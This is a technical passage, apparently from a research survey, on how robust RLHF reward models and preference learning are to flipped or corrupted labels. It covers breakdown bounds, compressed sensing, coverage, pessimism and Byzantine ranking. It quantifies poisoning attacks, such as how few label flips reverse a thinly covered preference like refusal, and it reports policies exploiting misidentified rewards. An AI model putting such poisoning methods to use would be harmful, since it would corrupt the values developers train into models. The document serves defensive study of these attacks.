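The bound is also a weak measure of safety, because it treats a vector that lies almost in a hyperplane like one that lies far outside it. Suppose every vector in the repeated design moves by a random amount of about 0.001 in each coordinate. The vectors are then in general position, and the ceiling rises from 50 to 496. Corrupting the repeats on one direction no longer sends the estimate to infinity, because the other 900 outcomes now contain a little information about that direction. But if the errors in the outcomes have a standard deviation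 of 1, these 900 outcomes determine the weight only to within about 33 units, so the estimate can be finite but useless. For the same reason, a high ceiling would be weak evidence that real preference data is safe. If the 160,800 difference vectors of HH-RLHF were in general position in 3,072 dimensions, the ceiling would be 49%, even if only a few of the pairs differed noticeably on refusal.

### Why common losses often fall short of the ceiling

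The bound limits the best possible estimator, and many popular ones do worse. Least squares breaks down after a single corrupted outcome, because an extreme enough outcome can move the fit arbitrarily far. M-estimators minimise a sum of losses over the residuals (the gaps between outcomes and predictions). Mizera and Müller show that the breakdown point of a robust M-estimator depends on how fast its loss grows for large residuals.

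If the loss grows in proportion to the residual, as it does for least absolute deviations (L1) and the Huber loss, an outcome's influence on a direction b is proportional to |x·b|. Moving the estimate far along b raises the loss on the honest outcomes in proportion to their total |x·b|, and can lower the loss on the corrupted outcomes by the same amount per unit of |x·b|. The estimate breaks down roughly when the corrupted outcomes account for half of the total |x·b| across all outcomes, so an adversary corrupts the outcomes with the largest |x·b|. If the loss grows only logarithmically, as in the Cauchy estimator, the size of |x·b| hardly matters for very large residuals. Each outcome with nonzero x·b then counts equally, and the estimator reaches the ceiling for any method.

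For example, suppose 100 outcomes all test one feature, with a difference of 1 in ninety of them and a difference of 9 in the other ten. The ceiling is 50 corrupted outcomes. Under L1, the ten large differences have the same total weight as the ninety small ones, so corrupting those ten outcomes is enough to make it fail. If all the differences were the same size, L1 would reach the ceiling of 50.

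L1 also falls short of the ceiling in varied designs. When the model includes an intercept, Mizera and Müller show that L1 breaks down at about a quarter of the outcomes at best, or 250 of 1,000. Preference models usually have no intercept, but variation in the size of the projections, |x·b|, causes a similar loss. For Gaussian design vectors and a large sample, the 24% of outcomes with the largest |x·b| make up half of its total, so L1 breaks down at about 24% while the ceiling is close to 50%. By contrast, L1 and Huber reach the ceiling in the design with 100 repeats on each of ten directions, but that ceiling is only 5%. Varied data raise the ceiling for every method, but a method needs a suitable loss to benefit fully. Classical designs that make estimates as precise as possible often concentrate on a few repeated points, which lowers the ceiling.

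The estimators that reach the ceiling are harder to compute. The Cauchy loss is not convex, so an optimiser can stop at a local minimum. Mizera and Müller warn that when the scale of the errors is also unknown, changing a single outcome can make a local minimum diverge to infinity, even though the global minimum stays bounded under nearly 50% contamination. Their guarantees also assume that the adversary changes only outcomes, as a hostile annotator would. If the adversary can also choose design vectors, for example by injecting whole comparisons into a preference dataset, L1 and Huber break down after one corrupted data point, just as least squares does.

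The "logistic" estimator that Mizera and Müller list alongside the L1 and Huber estimators is for real-valued outcomes whose errors follow a logistic distribution. It is not the logistic regression behind the Bradley–Terry model.

### Binary labels

The proof of the hyperplane bound adds t·x·b to outcomes, so it needs outcomes that can take any value. A preference label has only two values, so the bound has no direct counterpart for single labels. *Breakdown and groups* gives an extreme example from logistic regression, where an estimator that always returns zero respects the symmetries of the model and has a breakdown point of 1. A high breakdown point is therefore of little use unless the estimator also learns from clean data.

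The bound's formula does reappear for counts. In 2003 Müller and Neykov proved a result for trimmed likelihood estimators, which fit the model to the observations it explains best and drop the rest. Their paper *Breakdown Point and Computation of Trimmed Likelihood Estimators in Generalized Linear Models* reviews the theorem and applies it to vaccination data. The data give the number of successful vaccinations in each of nine groups of 200 to 230 people, and the model has four coefficients. Six of the nine groups lie in one hyperplane, so the best breakdown point is ⌊(9 − 6 + 1)/2⌋ = 2 groups. Neykov and Müller replaced one group with a fictitious one in which every vaccination failed. The trimmed estimate changed by 0.07 on average per coefficient, whether the false group had 10 members or 1,000. The ordinary estimate changed by 0.15 with 10 members and by 1.11 with 1,000. With two false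 groups the trimmed estimate also broke down, and its error grew to 0.67.

This theorem does not cover single labels. A single label penalises the model for predicting a probability near 0 or near 1, but not both. A group with both successes and failures penalises both, which keeps the parameters finite. Neykov and Müller had to drop two observations from a toxicology dataset because none of the subjects in them had responded. Trimming single labels can also send the fitted weight to infinity, because the labels that fit worst are often the ones that disagree with the majority, and the rest may be unanimous without them.

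*Robust estimation in generalized linear models based on the normal quantiles* (2026) describes a related problem with discrete outcomes such as counts. When most outcomes are zero, a robust estimator can treat correct nonzero observations as outliers and estimate that almost every outcome is zero. A method that discards surprising preference labels could similarly discard the few that record a rare but real preference.

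*The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) proves that adding bad observations to an ordinary logistic regression cannot make the estimate explode to infinity, as long as the original labels are mixed enough to give a finite fit, but can make it implode to zero. For each feature, the adversary adds two observations with an enormous value on that feature and opposite labels. Any substantial weight on the feature then produces a very large loss on one of the two, so the fit shrinks all weights towards zero. With ten features, 20 such observations suffice, however many clean ones there are. The same construction works for a Bradley–Terry model, but the adversary must control the features and have responses extreme enough to produce enormous feature values.

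In a test on real data, Croux and colleagues added one observation to 39 records of how blood vessels in the skin react to breathing. As they moved it further out on the wrong side, both slopes fell from about 5 towards zero, and the share of correct classifications fell towards 50%. This implosion is hard to notice because the standard errors do not become very large. Dropping observations with outlying features before fitting removed almost all of the effect. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) adds that implosion can also make a relevant feature look irrelevant in methods that select features by shrinking weak coefficients to zero.

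Croux and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Christmann for an adversary who replaces observations instead of adding them. Any sensible estimator grows without bound once the adversary has replaced the observations that keep the two labels overlapping. Label flips alone can do this, as when two flips made all ten labels on B agree. Flipping three of the favourable labels instead brings the weight on B to exactly zero.

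The sign reversal that comes with a fourth flip would probably worry a developer more than a weight that explodes or vanishes, but neither definition of breakdown covers it. A weight that goes from 1.39 to −0.41 has neither exploded nor vanished. Croux and colleagues note that the direction of the weight vector can never break down in their sense, because the set of directions has no boundary. To measure this kind of damage, a theory has to bound the error in the direction itself.

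### Recovering a direction from signs

One-bit compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, provides such bounds. The task is to recover an unknown vector θ from the signs of a·θ for many known measurement vectors a. The theory usually assumes that θ is sparse, with only k of its n entries nonzero. In preference terms, θ holds the weights, a is a difference vector, and the sign is the label from an annotator who always picks the response with the higher score. The signs don't depend on the length of θ, so the aim is to recover its direction. They don't depend on the length of a either (*One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming*, 2011). Lengthening a difference vector therefore doesn't change its noiseless label, though it can still give that comparison more influence on a particular fitting method.

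Matsumoto and Mazumdar (2023), in *Robust 1-bit Compressed Sensing with Iterative Hard Thresholding*, analyse an algorithm that starts from a random sparse guess. At each step it finds the labels that the guess gets wrong, moves the guess to correct them, keeps only the k largest entries and rescales the result to length one. The measurement vectors are Gaussian, so they point in random directions. An adversary who knows everything may flip any fraction τ of the labels. With a number of measurements of order k/ε, up to logarithms, the final distance from the true unit vector is at most

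ε + C · ( √(ετ) + τ √log(1/τ) )

where C is a constant. More measurements reduce ε but not the last term, so the flips cost an error of order τ up to a logarithmic factor. The algorithm does not need to know τ, and with high probability a single draw of measurement vectors works for every sparse θ.

If the number of flips stays fixed while the dataset grows, τ shrinks. With random directions, the damage shrinks too, because almost every new comparison gives information about every feature. In the earlier example, the 900 extra comparisons were all on A, so B stayed as vulnerable as before.

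The theorem describes how the error scales, but it is too loose to certify a real dataset. With Matsumoto and Mazumdar's explicit constants, the bound exceeds 2, the largest possible distance between two unit vectors, once the adversary flips more than about 0.1% of the labels. For ten relevant features out of 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires more than 200 million measurements. The algorithm may do much better than the proof guarantees.

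### What no method can avoid

*Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals* (Chen, Mazumdar and Yuan, 2026) gives a short argument that an error of order τ is unavoidable. For Gaussian measurements, two weight vectors at an angle of 9° produce different labels on about 9/180, or 5%, of comparisons. An adversary who can flip 5% of labels can leave them alone if the first vector is the true one, and flip those on which the two vectors disagree if the second is. Both cases then produce the same dataset, so any method gives the same answer in both, and that answer is at least 4.5° from one of the vectors. If the adversary instead flips half of the disputed labels in one case and the other half in the other, the vectors can be 18° apart and the unavoidable error rises to 9°. The hyperplane bound also relies on two possible truths that produce identical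 data.

Most of their paper concerns weights that are only approximately sparse, with a few large entries and many small ones. When no labels are flipped, the best possible error for exactly sparse weights is of order k/m, where m is the number of measurements. Chen and colleagues prove that for approximately sparse weights it is of order (k/m)^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes eight times as many measurements instead of twice as many. Adversarial flips raise the best possible error for these weights to order (k/m)^(1/3) + τ. If k/m is 0.001 and the constants are ignored, flipping 1% of the labels raises the error only from 0.1 to about 0.11. The new bounds hold for random measurement vectors, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether they hold for arbitrary ones.

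Random flips do much less harm than chosen ones. *One-bit compressed sensing with non-Gaussian measurements* (Ai, Lapanowski and colleagues, 2012) shows that accurate recovery is possible even when nearly half of the labels flip at random, given enough measurements and no single dominant weight. Independent flips with probability p weaken the average signal by a factor of 1 − 2p but do not push it in any particular direction. At p = 40%, a fifth of the signal remains, and the paper's type of bound then requires 25 times as many measurements for the same sampling error. If an adversary chooses the flips and keeps flipping the same fraction, extra measurements cannot remove the error.

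### When the directions are not random

Ai and colleagues also show that with some measurement vectors, no method can tell certain weight vectors apart, even with infinitely many measurements and no flips. Suppose every entry of every measurement vector is +1 or −1. The weight vectors (1, 0, 0, …), (1, 1/2, 0, …) and (1, −1/2, 0, …) then always produce the same labels, because the first entry contributes +1 or −1 to the score gap and the second contributes at most 1/2 in either direction, so the first determines the sign.

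In preference data, this would happen if the two responses in every comparison differed in both formatting and refusal, by the same amount each time, and formatting mattered twice as much to the annotator. The labels would show which formatting the annotator prefers, but not whether the annotator likes or dislikes refusals. A comparison in which only refusal differed would show that.

The problem disappears when no single entry dominates the weight vector, because many small contributions then add up to something close to a Gaussian. Inconsistent annotators also help. Under the Bradley–Terry model with weights (1, 1/2), a response that is better on both features wins 82% of the time, and one that is better on the first but worse on the second wins 62% of the time. With weights (1, −1/2) the two percentages swap, and with weights (1, 0) both are 73%, so one could identify the right weights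 from enough labels. This fits a remark in *1-Bit Matrix Completion* (2012) that the theory of sparse logistic regression allows non-Gaussian measurements, while the known guarantees for noiseless signs require Gaussian or similar ones. A language-model judge that returns the same verdict every time is closer to the noiseless case, so its labels may contain less information about secondary features than labels from people who sometimes disagree.

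### Which assumptions preference data meet

Preference data fit one assumption well when the attacker is a hostile annotator, who leaves the difference vectors unchanged, but not when the attacker injects comparisons. They fit the assumption of random directions badly, because some differences are far more common than others and comparisons from the same ranking are not independent. The coherence in Yang and colleagues' random sample is also 0.81, far higher than the roughly 0.16 expected from 401 random directions in 768 dimensions. The guarantee of an error of order τ therefore does not automatically apply to preference data.

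Whether the weights are sparse depends on the choice of features. People might judge responses by a few readable properties, such as length, tone and willingness to answer. A language model's internal features are not designed to match these properties, so a preference that depends on one property may involve hundreds of features. Sparsity matters less when comparisons greatly outnumber features. Chen and colleagues give a rate of order n/m for weights that are not sparse. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this would be about 0.02 for HH-RLHF with 3,072 features.

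The compressed-sensing bounds for chosen flips also assume that every clean label follows one linear rule. Real annotators disagree, and the worst-case theory would have to count every label that departs from the rule as a flip. If 20% of honest labels depart from it, τ is at least 0.2 before any attack. Treating the disagreement as random noise is more realistic, but then a theorem has to cover random noise and chosen flips together.

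Müller and Schäfer show in *Designs with High Breakdown Point in Nonlinear Models* that the link between breakdown and the number of vectors in a hyperplane can fail when the outcome depends nonlinearly on the parameters. The maximum number of wrong labels any method can survive then depends on both the design and the allowed range of parameters. This problem affects a policy that updates all its layers, but not a reward model with frozen features.

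Even with ideal data, some preferences would be better protected than others. Suppose the difference vectors are Gaussian, the labels are noiseless, and refusal has a weight of 0.1 in a weight vector of length one. Changing the sign of that weight changes about 6.4% of the labels. If an adversary flips half of these, or about 320 labels in a dataset of 10,000, no method can tell whether the annotators favour refusals. At a weight of 0.01, about 32 flips are enough. If only ten of the 10,000 comparisons involve refusal, and the responses in those ten differ in nothing else, five flips are enough at any weight.

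## Theory: which parts of the reward the data leaves undetermined

Even honest labels leave part of the reward uncertain, because annotators disagree and some directions receive only a few labels. The uncertainty is largest in these poorly covered directions, where a few flipped labels also distort the reward estimate most. The harm to the policy depends on whether it moves in those directions, and optimisation tends to push it there.

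### Error in covered and uncovered directions

Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for linear reward models fitted by maximum likelihood. If the Bradley–Terry model holds with true weights θ*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the fitted weights θ̂ satisfy

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ (Σ + λI) (θ̂ − θ*) ≤ C² [ (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ]

Here n is the number of comparisons, d the number of features, C a constant and B a limit on the length of the weight vector. The factor γ is the smallest p(1 − p) the bound allows for, so it shrinks when preferences can be very one-sided.

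The right-hand side bounds the total error on the left, where Σ weights the squared error in each direction by the data's coverage of that direction. A direction with a hundredth of another's coverage can therefore have ten times its error.

In the earlier dataset with 9,990 comparisons on formatting and 10 on refusal, the bound allows an error about 32 times larger on refusal than on formatting. If 80% of the labels agree on each feature, the usual standard errors are 0.025 for formatting and 0.79 for refusal. The fitted refusal weight of 1.39 is less than two standard errors from zero, even if no one has manipulated the data.

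A policy can still be good if it doesn't depend on the uncertain weights. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a setting where the algorithm is given the true linear reward and only the prompts are limited. With enough prompts, the true weights can be identified exactly if and only if the features vary in every direction. Even when they don't, the policy's loss shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is now the number of prompts, as long as the part of any response's features outside the covered directions also shrinks. Because the rewards are known, this result does not cover wrong labels.

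### Why optimisation finds the gaps

Suppose a policy can choose among 101 responses to a prompt. One has a true score of 1, and the data determine that score almost exactly. The other 100 have a true score of 0, but each depends on a different feature that only ten comparisons test, so its estimate has a standard error of about 0.63. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the 100 is the one with the largest upward error, and it averages about 1.6 if the errors are independent and normally distributed. A greedy policy, which takes the response with the highest estimate, therefore picks one of the 100 bad responses more than 99% of the time.

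Pessimism counters this by penalising uncertain rewards. In the example, subtracting two standard errors from every estimate makes the policy pick the good response about 98% of the time. Zhu and colleagues' version considers all weight vectors within the error bound, scores each policy by the one that gives it the lowest reward, and picks the policy with the highest score. This is equivalent to subtracting the error bound times the policy's coverage measure, defined in the first section, from its estimated reward.

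They prove that the pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times the error limit multiplied by the coverage measure of the best policy. The same guarantee holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so the pessimistic policy does not fall far behind any policy that the data cover well. They also construct a problem with four responses where the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 on average at every dataset size, while the pessimistic policy's loss falls as 1/√n. The greedy policy can keep failing only if some relevant direction stays thinly tested as the dataset grows. If every direction kept its share of the comparisons, the errors would shrink, and so would the greedy policy's loss.

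Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the KL divergence, also works as pessimism. For log-linear policies, this is true if both responses in each comparison are independent samples from the starting model. Let Δ be a small change in the policy's average features on one prompt, and S the covariance of the features under the starting model. The penalty is then approximately ½ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ. Under this sampling, Σ equals 2S, so the penalty becomes ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, the square of the coverage measure. But if other models wrote the responses, the starting model may vary widely in some respect that the comparisons hardly test. The penalty for changes in that respect is then weak, although pessimism about them should be strong.

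Pessimism also raises the number of labels an attacker must flip to change the policy. In the example of ten refusal comparisons, suppose that moving one unit in either direction from the starting model carries a fixed penalty of two standard errors, or 1.58. With clean labels, refusing more has a pessimistic value of 1.39 − 1.58 = −0.19 and complying more has −2.97, so the policy stays where it started. Four flips reverse the fitted weight but raise the value of complying more only to −1.17, and the attacker needs seven to make it positive. But the penalty also keeps the policy from refusing more when the labels are clean, even though eight of the ten favour refusing.

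### Corrupted comparisons and coverage

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) combines these ideas with robust estimation. The attacker sees the whole dataset and can change the labels, the features or both in a fraction ε of the comparisons. The method fits the reward by trimmed likelihood, as in the vaccination example, dropping a fraction ε of the comparisons before each refit. If the data cover every direction, it uses the fitted reward directly. Under weaker assumptions, it adds pessimism over a set of plausible weights.

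The guarantee depends on the type of coverage. In the table, the target policy is the one the method is meant to match. The rates omit constants, smaller terms and any dependence on the number of features.

| Coverage assumption | Requirement | Bound on the policy's loss | Reduction from halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | The average squared difference is at least ξ in every direction | About ε/ξ | About 50% |
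| Relative condition number | The target policy's differences are at most α times as large as the data's, on average of squares, in every direction | (αε)^(1/4) | 16% |
| Generalised coverage ratio | As above, and a constant ν limits how far the target policy's average features extend beyond the data | ν√ε | 29% |

These rates are guarantees for particular algorithms. Mandal and colleagues attribute the slow fourth-root rate to the limited information their method gets from the robust learning algorithm it uses, so attacks may do less damage than the bound allows.

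The ratio ε/ξ is roughly the number of corrupted comparisons divided by the number that test the least covered direction, since multiplying ε and ξ by the size of the dataset turns both into counts. If four comparisons are corrupted and ten test refusal, the least covered direction, the ratio is about 0.4 whether the dataset has 10,000 comparisons or a million, so adding comparisons on formatting does not help.

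The theorem for uniform coverage also requires ξ to be at least 5ε. For features of length at most one, this would allow 1,000 corrupted comparisons in the earlier dataset with 5,000 comparisons each on formatting and refusal, but only two in the dataset with ten comparisons on refusal. The number of comparisons must grow as 1/ε², so the theorem would cover a corruption rate of two in 10,000 only if the dataset had tens of millions of comparisons. The theory assumes linear rewards, and Mandal and colleagues tested it only in a simulated grid world.

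### Comparisons as a graph

Coverage is easier to picture when each item in a fixed set has its own score, as chatbots do on a leaderboard. The items are the nodes of a graph, and an edge joins each pair that someone compares. The difference vector for a comparison has +1 for one item, −1 for the other and 0 elsewhere, so the covariance matrix Σ is the graph's Laplacian, with each edge weighted by its share of the comparisons.

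The smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian is always zero, because adding the same number to every score changes no comparison. The second-smallest, λ₂, shows how well the comparisons tie the items together. It is zero if the graph falls into separate pieces and small if only a few comparisons connect two large groups. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), the expected squared error of the maximum likelihood scores, summed over d items, is at most a constant times

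d / (λ₂n)

λ₂ is at most 2/(d − 1), which a complete graph reaches when every pair is compared equally often. The error for this graph is of order d²/n, and no graph can improve on that by more than a constant factor. A "barbell" graph, made of two equal-sized complete clusters joined by one edge, has a λ₂ of order 1/d³. Shah and colleagues show that its worst-case error lies between orders d³/n and d⁴/n. In their simulations, errors were largest for the barbell and a simple chain of items, and smallest for the complete graph and a star, where every other item is compared only with one central item.

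A barbell graph on 20 items has two clusters of ten, with every pair compared within each cluster and a single edge between the clusters. With 100 comparisons on each of its 91 edges, it has 9,100 comparisons and a λ₂ of 0.0019, against 0.105 for the complete graph. If all items are about equally good, the total squared error of the estimated rewards is about four times that of a complete graph with the same number of comparisons. About three quarters of the barbell's error is in the direction that separates the clusters.

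Every ranking across the clusters depends on the link, because the gap between two items on opposite sides is the sum of three parts: the gap from one item to its end of the link, the gap across the link, and the gap from the other end to the other item. The comparisons inside each cluster determine the first and last parts but not the middle one. Suppose the items within each cluster are equally good, and 60 of the 100 labels on the link favour the left cluster. Flipping 11 of those 60 labels, which is 0.12% of all labels in the dataset, leaves 49 favourable and puts all ten items on the left below all ten on the right. In a complete graph with the same preferences and the same total of 9,100 comparisons, about 4,790 comparisons cross between the clusters, and an attacker needs about 480 flips to get the same result.

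Testing on held-out comparisons can miss this weakness. Shah and colleagues prove that the Laplacian-weighted error is of order d/n for every connected graph, and this error is closely related to the accuracy of predictions for new comparisons drawn from the same pairs. In held-out data from the barbell, only about one comparison in 91 crosses the link.

The Bradley–Terry model allows gaps to add up along a path. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao et al., 2017) drops this model and assumes only that the items have an order and that the comparison probabilities respect it. Suppose A and C each beat B 70% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, A and C must have equal scores. Under the weaker assumption, A might beat C 70% of the time or lose 70% of the time, and no number of further comparisons with B can determine which. A star graph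 is among the best designs under Bradley–Terry, but it can therefore leave most pairs undetermined under the weaker assumption. Randomly assigning items to positions in the graph helps on average for many common designs.

### Hostile voters

An attacker may control some annotators without controlling which comparisons they receive. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) studies a population in which some voters follow the Bradley–Terry model while the rest collude and know the true scores, the algorithm and every honest vote. The paper tests Rank Centrality, a standard method that scores each item by how often a random walk among the items visits it, where the walk favours winners. If a constant fraction of voters always choose the worse item, Rank Centrality's error does not disappear as the number of items grows, even with many votes per pair.

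Their defence has each voter compare one item with all of its neighbours in the graph. It then looks for suspicious voters, whose answers, summed over some subset of those neighbours, are far from the median voter's. After these voters are removed, Rank Centrality recovers the scores as long as most voters are honest. If at least half the voters are hostile, no method can succeed for every set of true scores, because two different sets can produce votes that look the same.

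Random assignment protects the barbell link too. If 60% of honest labels favour the left cluster, about 17 hostile voters can reverse the result by labelling 17 of the link's 100 comparisons. If the developer assigns voters to comparisons at random, hostile voters must make up about 17% of all voters to have the same effect on average. The results of Datar and colleagues apply to random graphs, which are usually much better connected than a barbell. Their defence also needs a record of who gave which label.

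They also describe two earlier models with weaker or different attackers. Suh and colleagues (2017) assumed that hostile voters reverse the honest probabilities, which has the same effect as flipping labels at random at a rate equal to the share of hostile voters. Agarwal and colleagues (2020) assumed that an attacker corrupts all votes on some pairs and none on the others. In a complete graph, other paths between the two items in a corrupted pair can expose the corruption. The barbell has no other path across its link, so a corrupted link is consistent with the rest of the data.

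### How reward models generalise

A language model's reward network can carry information between responses that nobody compared. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng et al., 2025) represents this with a graph of every possible response to one prompt, in which some edges stand for human comparisons and others for similarities that the model learned in pretraining. The uncertainty about the reward gap between two responses is the variance that accumulates along the paths between them. A typical path follows similarity edges within a cluster of related responses and crosses to another cluster through a comparison. In this model, if only a few comparisons connect two clusters, a wrong label on one of them would affect both clusters, as in the barbell, although the paper does not analyse attacks.

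They use the theory to compare the usual way of generating responses, which samples each one independently, with building a tree in which responses share openings and then branch. For varied tasks with little data, the theory predicts that the tree reduces uncertainty by a factor of order (log n)^(1−a) / log log n, where a, between 0 and 1, describes how the responses cluster. For n = 20,000 comparisons and a = 0.5, this factor is about 1.4, ignoring constants. When similarity edges carry almost no uncertainty, the theory predicts that independent sampling does better.

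The theory models a fully trained reward model as an ideal Bayesian reasoner on this graph, but Qiu and colleagues did not measure the similarity edges of a real model. Their experiments support the prediction indirectly. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on about 20,000 GPT-4-labelled comparisons for each of three tasks. Policies trained with the tree-based reward model won 74% of contests against the independent version on dialogue, 63% on school mathematics and 58% on summarisation, as judged by GPT-4. These win rates do not show that the tree structure helped for the reason proposed in the theory, or that it makes the reward model less sensitive to wrong labels.

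Other theory replaces the graph with assumptions about the reward function. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss of a greedy policy when the true reward is a smooth function of its inputs. The bound is tighter when preferences are clear, because a small error in the reward then rarely changes which response ranks first. If the mean squared error of the reward is 0.001, the bound on the loss is of order 0.1 with no assumption about clarity and approaches order 0.001 when the best response is always clearly better. In high dimensions, the reward error falls very slowly as data is added. With 3,072 inputs and a twice-smooth reward, doubling the data lowers the bound's main term by less than 0.1%, so the bound is informative only if the reward depends on far fewer dimensions. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement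 Learning from Human Feedback* uses a linear approximation around the learned parameters, much as the influence functions in the earlier section do, so it does not have to restrict the complexity of the reward model.

### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Early experiments by Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed what happens when a policy leaves the covered region. The team used simulated robots and small neural networks. For each task, they took a policy trained on the true reward, replaced some share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones, and recorded the resulting runs. They labelled pairs of runs using the true reward, trained a reward model on the labels, and trained a new policy on the learned reward.

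In the largest dataset, 324 runs yielded 52,326 comparisons, one for every possible pair. These comparisons form a complete graph, the best design for ranking those runs, but they contain no information about behaviour that appears in none of the runs.

| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
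| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward model scored the bad policy above the one trained on the true reward, so the fault lay in the learned reward rather than the optimiser. The feeding robot moved its spoon behind the person's head. Most of the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front, where moving further in the same direction was an improvement, and the reward model extended this pattern past the mouth. The reaching robot spun its arm because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the data.

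Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching robot but not the feeding robot, whose error involved a relevant input, the distance from spoon to mouth. Data that vary along every input can therefore still have inadequate coverage if they include only part of the range over which a nonlinear reward changes.

Label noise made these failures worse. Tien and colleagues flipped 10% of labels at random and, separately, simulated a user who follows the Bradley–Terry model and so mislabels mostly close comparisons. The simulated user mislabelled under 3% of the comparisons, yet the resulting policies performed much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Increasing the data from 7,140 comparisons to 52,326 made the noisy results worse, although the share of wrong labels barely changed. In the feeding task, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true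 reward on the recorded runs than the one learned from clean labels (distances of 0.136 and 0.165). On behaviour that the policies reached during training, it was farther from the true reward (0.164 and 0.130).

These errors were random, so the experiment does not show what deliberately chosen flips would do. The results also varied by task. On a simulated running robot whose reward depends mainly on forward speed, the two larger datasets produced a roughly correct reward.

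Two apparent remedies failed. The first, which resembles pessimism, penalised the policy for leaving the distribution of the recorded runs. The theory of pessimism assumes that the uncertainty estimate remains valid wherever the policy goes. However, the team estimated the distance with a separate pretrained network, and the policy learned to exploit that network's errors too. The second remedy collected new labels on the policy's own behaviour over 50 rounds. Test error stayed low but the policies still performed poorly, so in these trials new comparisons did not fill the gaps in the data quickly enough.

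Later work found related problems in language models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* reports that a reward model can learn to score responses with little regard to the prompt, which may make it generalise poorly to new prompt-response pairs. The paper's method separates out the part of the reward that depends only on the response and uses it to decide which comparisons to prioritise in training. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat such failures as a problem of causal inference. They add that traits of individual users can confound the link between a response's features and its label, a problem the robot experiments did not have. For example, if people who ask medical questions happen to prefer short answers, the data cannot separate the effect of the topic from that of the person unless other users ask medical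 questions too.

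## Experiments with random label noise

The robot experiments used small networks and simulated labels. Several teams have since run similar tests on language models by reversing a random share of the labels in a real preference dataset, retraining, and measuring the change. Accuracy on held-out comparisons usually falls little until the noise is heavy, but the gaps between the scores that determine it shrink at much lower noise levels. A preference that few test comparisons cover can also reverse without visibly changing average accuracy.

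### Accuracy and confidence

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, votes from Chatbot Arena, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety. They reported that performance held up until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels. At 30%, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. Keeping 79% can leave a model only slightly better than guessing, which gives 50%. For example, a model whose accuracy was originally 70% would then be right about 55% of the time.

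As the noise increased, the predicted probability that the chosen response would win moved towards 0.5. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it doesn't reflect this change until the order of the scores reverses. Calibration improved on UltraFeedback, where the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from 0.183 to 0.086 with 30% of the labels flipped, presumably because the original model had been overconfident.

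### Why random flips largely cancel

Random flips of favourable and unfavourable labels partly offset each other, so flipping labels at a rate ε only shrinks the average signal, by the factor 1 − 2ε given earlier. When 30% of labels are flipped, an 80% preference becomes 62%, and the fitted weight falls from 1.39 to 0.49 but keeps its sign. The average shrinkage is the same for any number of comparisons, but the scatter around the average depends on how many comparisons test the feature.

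In the earlier dataset with 9,990 comparisons on formatting and 10 on refusal, 80% of the labels on each favour the feature. Flipping each label with a probability of 30% leaves an average of about 6,194 favourable formatting labels, with a standard deviation of 46. This average is 26 standard deviations above 4,995, where the majority would disappear. On refusal, an average of 6.2 favourable labels remain, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The weight on refusal turns negative with a probability of 12% and falls to exactly zero with a probability of 19%. If a dataset had a hundred features like refusal, about twelve would end up with the wrong sign.

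The reversal would barely change the score on a benchmark with the same mix of comparisons. Refusal determines the outcome of one in 1,000 test comparisons, so getting its sign wrong lowers average accuracy by 0.06 percentage points.

### The gap between accuracy and reward margin

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested annotators for choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. Fifty annotators each picked the better of two responses in 20 trials. In four of these trials, the next page showed the rejected response as the one they had picked and asked them to justify the choice. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, so asking annotators to review their choices may not catch many reversed labels.

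Wu flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels in HH-RLHF to see how reversed labels affect training. The experiment used two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters, five training runs per flip rate) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters, three runs per flip rate). Each run made one pass through the data, and the test set of 8,552 comparisons kept its original labels.

The main measure was the reward margin, the average score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. On a fitted curve, the margin halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. In an ideal Bradley–Terry fit, it would halve at 25% for nearly even preferences and at about 15% where annotators agree 95% of the time. DeBERTa's rate falls within this range, but Gemma's is above it, so the linear calculation does not fully describe Gemma. Wu suggests that larger models tolerate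 more noise, but the two models also differ in architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

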